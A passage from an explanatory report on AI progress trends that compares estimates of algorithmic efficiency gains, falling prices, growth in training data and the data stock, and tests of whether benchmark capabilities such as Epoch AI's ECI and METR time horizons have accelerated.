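Ho and colleagues round this to 6×. Frontier models' scores rose by 0.55 points a year in total, so better algorithms and data account for a little over half of that.

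Because the calculation divides by k inside an exponent, small errors in k become large errors in the result. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, with an interval from 1× to 10×. The Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20× a year, with an interval from 7× to 50×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Excluding it would have lowered their headline estimate from 6× to between 4× and 5×, so the headline estimate depends on twelve models from one company.

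The best-known statistical estimate comes from an older paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Using data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell to about a third each year. They assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption can bias the result substantially in either direction.

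The assumption is false. Mertens and colleagues compared developers and found that the most efficient of them got the same MMLU-Pro score with about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed. Even models from the same company differed widely in efficiency. After removing such differences, they found that progress shared by the whole field had raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods they compare are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year.

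### Why estimates rose from 3× to 10×

In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, first author of both statistical studies, reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of 10× a year, but warned that it might change from one day to the next. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates to reach 2.5×, giving most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than train it.

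| Estimate | Method | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 (images) | Least compute | 1.7× | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama generations) |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute, then judgement | 16×, then 20× | 2–200× (80%, for the 20×) |
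| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Statistical model | about 3.5× | – |
| Anson Ho, February 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Pooled estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The 3× figure from 2024 and the 10× figure from 2026 measure different things, so they don't show that algorithmic progress has more than tripled its pace. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its data end in 2023. The 10× figure also includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training, so the 10× figure is a judgement, not a measurement.

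The interval around the older estimate already contains 10×, and the newest figure in the table is among the lowest. To detect acceleration, researchers would have to apply one method to two periods and find a higher rate in the later one, but the table contains no two estimates that allow this comparison. Anson Ho still thinks that progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, but doesn't know how fast it was before.

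### Gains that grow with scale

If the high estimates are right, it's unclear where the gains come from. At 10× a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. But as Anson Ho points out, the designs of the two models aren't that different.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues built a small Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, and reversed later improvements to the design one at a time. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements gave a gain of less than 2×, and the gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains over the older *LSTM*, a network that reads text one word after another, came to 21.7×, but the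 measured gain from all the improvements combined was only 7.9×. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than 100× of the roughly 22,000× gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The rest of the gap may come from the size of the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the Transformer's advantage grew. To match the error a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match the lower error a Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it needed 29 times as much. An earlier version of the paper gave these figures as 6.3 and 26.

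The curves they fitted show how fast the advantage grows. With C as compute, the avoidable part of the prediction error is

- 86.2 · C^(−0.093) for the Transformer
- 39.7 · C^(−0.067) for the LSTM.

To match the Transformer's error, the LSTM's compute must grow as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or 1.39. The ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

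Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers improved efficiency by 352×. A correction known as Chinchilla scaling, which led developers to train smaller models on more data for the same compute, contributed a further 3.7×. All other changes together contributed 2.6×. The total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two changes, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

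The extrapolation is the weak step because the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ operations, and the result holds only if both curves keep their slopes over at least another four orders of magnitude. The total falls to 485× if the difference between the slopes is 25% smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860× if it is 25% larger. Developers have also spent years tuning Transformers at large scale but have done little of this for LSTMs, so a well-tuned large LSTM might do better than the curve predicts. The experiments give good evidence that the advantage grows with scale, but only a rough idea of how large it has become.

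If it does grow, then algorithmic progress and growth in compute are not independent. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and invented nothing since, but had kept adding compute, their efficiency measured against LSTMs would still have risen every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a fixed Transformer design, trained with steadily more compute, gains about 63% a year in efficiency against LSTMs and nothing against a plainer Transformer. Both figures are correct, so a rate of algorithmic progress means little without a stated reference algorithm.

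The measured gain is much smaller when compute is held fixed. Using the earlier version of the results, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but only 155× with compute constant at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. The true dependence on scale may be stronger, because Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. Forethought cites one study that finds a gain of 7× at 10²² operations and another that finds 20× at 10²⁰. The two studies differ widely on the size of the gain, but both find that it rises with compute.

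This can mislead anyone looking for acceleration. A faster buildout of chips would raise measured algorithmic progress even if researchers had no more good ideas than before, and a chip shortage would lower it.

### Progress at the frontier and catching up

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to how quickly others match an existing capability with less compute, or to how much better the best models become without more compute. Catching up is easier because a model that already has the capability can serve as a teacher. This process, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to train a capable small model, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than its teacher. The least-compute method measures catching up, so its high rates don't apply to improvements in the best models.

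Mertens and colleagues find that, below the frontier, better techniques cut the compute needed for a 15% score by a factor of 50. But at the frontier, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of their last period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best of their first.

That figure overstates how fast the frontier moved. Their data leave out GPT-4 as a starting point, though it came out before Llama 2 and was more capable. Epoch AI estimates that even Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run, used only 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Because compute grew less, algorithms must have contributed more to the improvement. Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms and data account for a little over half of the gain seems more plausible for the frontier, although its margin of error is large.

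Steven Byrnes, who describes himself as no expert on language models, disputes the fast estimates. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, he argues that it is a coincidence that three well-known estimates all come to roughly 3× to 4× a year. He regards the eight-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* as mostly an artefact of one-time gains from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which grew as developers added compute. He thinks other improvements to the learning algorithm itself since 2018 total less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

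Byrnes is more critical of the figure of 4× a year, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025. Over seven years it would compound to 16,000×, which Byrnes finds absurd. Amodei may have meant only the current rate, since he also said that progress had probably sped up. Byrnes rejects that reading, but the sentence he quotes is consistent with it. He accepts the third figure, an estimate of 3× a year based on falling prices, as a description of running costs, and he attributes most of it to distillation.

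Byrnes tests his view on nanochat, a small program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI's original training in 2019 cost about $43,000, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributes 6× of this to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning algorithms, 2.5× to more efficient use of the chips and 8× to better data. Unlike the total, this split is guesswork. Excluding the hardware gain leaves a 100-fold improvement in seven years, or 1.9× a year, far below Scher's 16×. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the slow rate fits the finding that algorithmic gains are smaller at small scale.

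### Falling prices as a cross-check

The price of using a model at a fixed level of capability provides a check that doesn't require estimating training compute. Prices have fallen quickly, though estimates of the rate vary. Stanford's *AI Index 2025* reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 17× a year. Epoch AI has found declines of 9×, 40× and 900× a year at three different levels of capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by another team led by Hans Gundlach, finds declines of 5× to 10× a year.

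The estimates differ partly because they use different units. The larger figures mostly track the price per token (a word or part of one). Reasoning models write many more tokens for each answer, so the price per token can fall much faster than the cost of solving a problem. *The Price of Progress* instead uses the cost of running a whole benchmark. The estimates also depend on the level of capability. Prices have fallen faster at higher levels, where the record is also shorter, and converting a steep fall over a few months to a yearly rate produces a very large number.

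Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. *The Price of Progress* corrects for both by looking only at openly available models, which many companies compete to offer, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain is about 3× a year. Tadepalli uses a figure of 3.2× from the same line of research, measured on a test of graduate-level science questions. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, and multiplying the two rates would give a 4.8× yearly fall in cost, close to the lower end of the uncorrected range.

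The agreement with the 3× estimate for pretraining is weaker support than it looks. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* warns against comparing the *AI Index* figure with estimates of training efficiency, and the same caution applies here. A company can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. Its customers would then pay less for the same capability even though training had become less efficient.

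### Effective compute and double counting

With training compute growing 5× a year, using the high estimate of efficiency instead of the low one makes a large difference to effective compute.

| Efficiency gain a year | Effective compute a year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 5.2 months | 125× |
| 3× | 5 × 3 = 15× | 3.1 months | about 3,400× |
| 10× | 5 × 10 = 50× | 2.1 months | 125,000× |

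The doubling times in the last two rows differ by only a month, but after three years the levels differ 37-fold. Published calculations tend to use low values. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for higher spending and 3× for algorithms, and rounds the product of 11.25× down to 10× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gain from algorithms at 2× to 6×. Multiplying that by 5× for compute would give 10× to 30×. None of these rates implies acceleration if it stays constant.

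Multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency treats the two as independent, but they overlap in at least three ways. The largest overlap comes from algorithmic gains that grow with scale, because adding chips raises both factors. In Forethought's comparison, efficiency grows 3.3× a year when compute is also growing, but only 1.9× when compute is fixed. If developers stopped adding compute, growth in effective compute would fall from about 16× a year to 1.9×, not to the 3.3× that the multiplication suggests.

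Gains from hardware and software also overlap. Byrnes gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and then works back up to 60%. Its engineers can claim a 1.5× gain, but anyone who assumed 60% use when counting the new chips has already included it. Low-precision arithmetic causes the same problem. New chips can perform more 8-bit operations per dollar, which raises hardware performance, and the methods that let a model train well at 8 bits may be counted again as an algorithmic gain.

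Distillation adds a third overlap, since the teacher's training run counts towards growth in compute while the student's low compute use counts as efficiency. Multiplying 5× growth in compute by a fast catch-up rate, such as Scher's 16×, gives 80× a year. That figure describes neither the largest models nor much smaller ones, because it combines the compute of the former with the savings of the latter.

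Other errors make the statistical estimates too low, because they largely miss gains from post-training. One estimate is that switching to reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, though these models cost more to run. A jump of that size would raise the usual gain from 3× a year to about 6× if the benefits were spread over three years, or to 30× for a single year if they all arrived then. The published series aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

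## Measuring growth in training data

Part of the gain that researchers credit to better algorithms comes from better training data. Analysts have usually measured training data by its quantity, which worked reasonably well until about 2024. Quantity has since become a poor measure of improvement, because many of the ways developers now improve their data don't add to the amount, and some reduce it.

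### Tokens and dataset size

Language models process text as tokens. One token of English averages about 0.8 words, or four bytes of plain text. Our World in Data (2026) defines dataset size as the number of distinct data points a model learns from, so each counts once however many times the model trains on it. A model that trains four times on the same trillion tokens has a dataset of one trillion tokens but trains on four trillion in total. Developers don't always make clear in their announcements which of the two figures they mean.

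Tokens also differ between models, because developers split text in different ways. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, puts the model's training data at 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other splitting schemes it compares. A 20% discrepancy matters when datasets grow slowly, though it matters little when they double every year.

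### How much data a larger model needs

Training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Earlier research had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. They found that model and dataset should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

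To test this, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%.

At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and the formula becomes

D = √(20 · C / 6).

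Chinchilla's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations gives a best dataset size of √(1.92 × 10²⁴), or 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times that budget gives √(1.92 × 10²⁵), or 4.4 trillion tokens, for a model with about 220 billion parameters. A tenfold rise in compute therefore requires about 3.2 (√10) times as much data. Compute for the largest training runs is growing 5× a year, so the best dataset size would grow about 2.2× (√5) a year.

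One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which didn't fit their own model. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the discrepancy arose because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected fit gives about 20, like the other two methods. The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study which found that a model trained on higher-quality data needs fewer tokens per parameter, so better data can reduce the amount a developer wants.

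### Dataset growth to 2025, and the pause since

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7× a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found 2.4× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 3.0×, using about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. An older analysis, *Trends in training dataset sizes*, found about 1.6×, with the caveat that its sample was small. The estimates use different models and years, so the higher figures don't show that growth sped up.

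The largest datasets that developers have disclosed, or that Epoch AI has estimated, show the trend more clearly. The first six figures below come from Epoch AI's table of models, and the last comes from *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 models.

| Model | Date | Training data, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
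| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 0.30 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | more than 32 |

From GPT-3 to Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the training dataset grew 97-fold in just under five years. That is 2.5× a year, probably the best single figure for the period. It is close to the 2.2× implied by the Chinchilla ratio, but the growth was very uneven. Large models were trained on about 300 billion tokens until Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this was too few. Meta then went well beyond their ratio, training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on more than 200 tokens per parameter. This practice, called *overtraining*, uses extra compute during training but produces a smaller model that needs less compute to run. Both increases came from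 decisions about how to divide compute between model size and data, and neither is likely to happen again on the same scale.

The published record has hardly grown since April 2025. Kimi K2.5, another large model of 2026, was made by training Kimi K2 on an additional 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Epoch AI lists 16 trillion tokens for the original Kimi K2, which brings the total to about 31 trillion. If the record had kept growing 2.4× a year, it would have reached about 100 trillion tokens by June 2026.

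Epoch AI's table, which ends in August 2025, contains one much larger value, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But it lists only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released the same day, so the large value may well be an estimation error. The leading closed developers don't publish the size of their datasets, which may have kept growing.

### The stock of public human text

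Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much text people have put on the public web. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, and an average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, that makes

250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens of web text, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10–40% of deduplicated web text was good enough for training, and that training on it several times was equivalent to having three to five times as much data. These adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the web to grow by no more than 10% a year, far more slowly than training datasets.

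In June 2024 they forecast that language models would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. Overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027 if developers used five times the Chinchilla ratio, and to 2025 if they used a hundred times the ratio. In their first forecast, in 2022, they predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They assumed a stock of only 10 trillion tokens, because researchers did not yet know that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers, or that a model can be trained on the same data more than once without much loss.

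The period covered by the 2024 forecast has begun, and the disclosed datasets are still far smaller than the estimated stock of text. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens equal about an eighth of that stock, and models wrote some of that text. No published figures support the scenario in which developers exhausted the stock in 2025.

Undisclosed datasets could be much closer to the limit. Grok 4's record training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of them had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. At Llama 3's ratio, which is ten times higher, it would have needed 130 trillion, or nearly half the stock. It is therefore too early to tell whether the forecast is right. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find substitutes for human text before the shortage stopped progress. Developers now use several.

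### Better data that the count misses

Filtering can make a dataset smaller but better. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which keeping a tenth of the raw web text gave the best results, and repeating that tenth worked at least as well as adding the rest. The mixture of data also matters. The developers of Motif 3 started with 19 datasets, expanded to 57 during training and adjusted the proportions throughout, but the total of 12.5 trillion tokens doesn't reflect these changes.

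*Synthetic data* is training material that models produce. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any of the datasets in the table above. When developers can generate this much text, the size of a dataset no longer indicates how much useful material they have. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can also produce text that is increasingly uniform and less like human writing. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, was trained entirely on synthetic examples.

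Distillation now happens within a single project as well as between large and small models. After pretraining V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different subjects and then distilled them into one. The 32 trillion token figure includes only pretraining data.

Practice tasks are even harder to count. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Developers buy or build environments, such as working copies of the Airbnb and Amazon websites, and reward the model for completing a booking or a purchase. The model generates its own training text as it practises, so the number of tokens depends on how long the developer runs it. The number and difficulty of the tasks would be more informative, but developers rarely publish either.

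Spending could in principle be used to compare all these kinds of data, but the available figures are rough and come from outside the companies. The researcher Beren Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025. According to an Epoch AI newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. Millidge thinks spending on data could plausibly be growing 3× to 4× a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says he lacks the data to establish it.

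This money pays for expertise more than volume. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. A few thousand worked solutions from doctors or mathematicians cost far less and can give a model knowledge that isn't on the web.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

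Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. In his experience, few changes to algorithms since about 2022 have had a large effect, apart from reinforcement learning and new ways of dividing training into stages, both of which depend heavily on data. Over the same period, developers moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on material aimed at the tasks they wanted models to perform.

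Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which he considers almost identical in design to Llama 2 but vastly more capable. He also points to Microsoft's Phi models, which improved substantially at a fixed size and amount of compute. Differences other than data quality weaken the comparison with Llama 2. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest Qwen3 model was trained on 18 times as many tokens as the largest Llama 2 model, with six times as much compute. Millidge says his case rests more on experience than on detailed evidence. To settle the question, he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

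*pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports much the same experiment. The researchers chose one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, or 1.51× a year, compared with a factor of 3.7, or 1.24× a year, for switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design.

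If these two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44×, but the newest design on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest design on the oldest data, or 1.57× a year. The study calls the gains mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget, but this evidently doesn't hold for the compute saved. The result still favours Millidge, although it doesn't show exactly how much of the gain came from data and how much from algorithms.

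The result also comes from very small models. Grok 4's training run was 50 million times larger. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they benefit more from careful filtering, while some design improvements only help at larger scale. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a later collection that added legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because the benchmarks don't cover such material. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data, examples written by experts and reinforcement learning, three of the main recent improvements in data.

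Anson Ho of Epoch AI agrees that better data explains much of the measured gain, but doubts it explains all of it. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. This is good evidence against the idea that distillation alone produces the high rates, but weaker evidence against Millidge's wider claim, because excluding distilled models doesn't remove the effect of better filtering or a better mix of sources. Researchers also can't reliably identify which models were trained on other models' outputs when developers don't disclose it. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute.

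### No series that could show acceleration

None of these measures can show whether data is improving faster than before. Token counts rose fastest between 2022 and 2025, when developers were correcting an earlier shortage and then overtraining their models. They have levelled off since, but that doesn't show that data has stopped improving. The spending estimates cover a single year. The experiment with designs and datasets does measure improvement in data, but its results are too noisy to compare the two halves of the period. It also covers only pretraining, whereas much of the progress of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Repeating the experiment each year on the same tests could eventually produce a usable series.

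## Testing whether model capabilities have sped up

To find out whether models have started to improve faster, researchers have to measure capability directly, over several years and on a single scale, because the series for compute, algorithms and data don't show it. Two measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon, have long enough records. Both rose faster from 2024 on, but the size of the speed-up depends on the baseline, and some of it may be an effect of the scales.

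### How Epoch AI and METR put models on a scale

A single benchmark is only useful for a short time. Weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%, so the benchmark can only rank the models in between. Epoch AI gets around this by combining about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty. In the formula that Ho and colleagues developed for this, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

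score = σ(α · (C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a high slope, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores for 179 models. Few models have a score on every benchmark, but two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, then A and C can go on the same scale. The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

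A single capability score can't describe a model completely. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better on a programming benchmark than their score predicts, and worse on one that uses images.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon from three sets of software tasks: SWAA (very short, single-step tasks), HCAST (longer ones) and RE-Bench (research engineering). METR measures how long skilled people take on each task and runs each model about eight times on it. It then fits a logistic curve,

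chance of success = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the time a person needs and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The model itself may need much less time than a person does. The formula is the ECI's formula with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks an 80% horizon, which is shorter and may not rise when the 50% horizon does. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the record 50% horizon from about 160 minutes to 290, but its 80% horizon was still about half an hour, which an earlier model had already reached.

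### Why exponential inputs may give only steady gains

Ho and colleagues calculated algorithmic gains on the assumption that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. Suppose that the same holds for effective compute, and that effective compute grows by a factor g each year from a starting value E₀. Capability after t years is then

C = k · ln(E₀ · gᵗ) + constant = (k · ln g) · t + constant.

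Capability therefore rises by the same amount, k · ln g, every year. Ho and colleagues' estimate of k is 0.168. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithms and data add 6×, effective compute grows 30× a year and capability rises by 0.168 × ln 30 = 0.57 units a year. (These are the study's original units, each worth about 24 ECI points.)

If the growth of effective compute doubled to 60× a year, capability would rise by 0.69 units a year, only a fifth faster. For capability to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 900× a year, because doubling a logarithm means squaring the number. Rapid growth in chips and algorithms explains why capability keeps rising, but it isn't evidence that capability is accelerating, and even a speed-up in those inputs could be hard to detect in the models' capabilities.

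The same steady gain looks very different in minutes. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 · C − 4.58).

Each gain of ten ECI points, or 0.42 units, multiplies the horizon by about 4.7, so researchers test for acceleration using either the ECI or the logarithm of the horizon.

### A bend in April 2024

The simplest test is to check whether a line with one bend fits model scores over time better than a straight line. Epoch AI applied it to the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, fitting two lines that meet at each one, and kept the date with the smallest error. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after.

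A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise each extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and the bent line scored 43.6 against the straight line's 48.8 on AIC, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data at random, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. The 90% intervals are 1.3× to 3.1× for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

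This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ho and colleagues ran a similar search and also found a bend in April 2024, with a 1.95× speed-up. When they tested their method on synthetic data, it could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but when there was no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study. Epoch AI's analysis also compared the bent line only with a straight one, so it couldn't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

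### A test on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a harder test. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past data, so the report judged each curve by how well it predicted the capabilities of models not used to fit it.

The report fitted eight curves to each of four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. The other two were indexes built for the report, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

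| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant for each type of model |
| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c · ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Keeps rising |
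| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a set date |

For the ECI, the test began with models released up to June 2024. Epoch AI fitted each curve to those models' scores, predicted the scores of later models and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the data and repeated these steps. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. It also removed data points one at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time, to check whether the curve that performed best depended on a few models.

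The choice of models can also bias such a test. For example, if developers release small updates more often, a count by release makes progress look faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only the main numbered releases and one that drew straight lines between records. The main conclusions stayed the same.

On three of the four measures, progress clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. The reasoning split, which has one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the curves that keep steepening also predicted well, so the test doesn't show which curve progress follows.

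WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks. Developers have deliberately worked on both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. The results therefore don't show that models improved faster at tasks where quality is harder to judge, such as writing a legal argument or managing a project.

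### One speed-up or several?

The reasoning split describes a single speed-up followed by steady progress, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve on the ECI would mean that the pace keeps increasing. The later analysis behind Epoch AI's figures of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others supports the single speed-up, because it found that the frontier had advanced in a straight line since September 2024.

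In the table published with that analysis, the record rose by 13.4 points from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, a rate of 14.8 points a year. It rose by another 12.5 points from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 14.9 points a year. The pace therefore hardly changed within the era of reasoning models, although METR found a recent speed-up at Anthropic.

The two lines also explain why the bend appears in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 points and the other line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen before the jump to reach the later points. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other one in February 2024. The April date therefore probably results from the method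 rather than from a change that month.

Reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration, because around the same time developers began using much more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute on each answer. The change was too large to be explained by growth in training compute alone. Ho and colleagues measured gains of 0.352 units a year before the bend they found and 0.689 after it. With k at 0.168, these correspond to effective compute growing about 8× a year before the bend and 60× after. If training compute grew 5× a year throughout, the remaining gain would have risen from 1.6× to 12× a year. The 12× figure looks high for better algorithms and data alone, but it also includes the effect of the extra compute used on each answer, which isn't counted in training compute.

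### How the baseline changes the result

Different choices of baseline can produce a sevenfold speed-up, a twofold one or none at all from nearly the same data.

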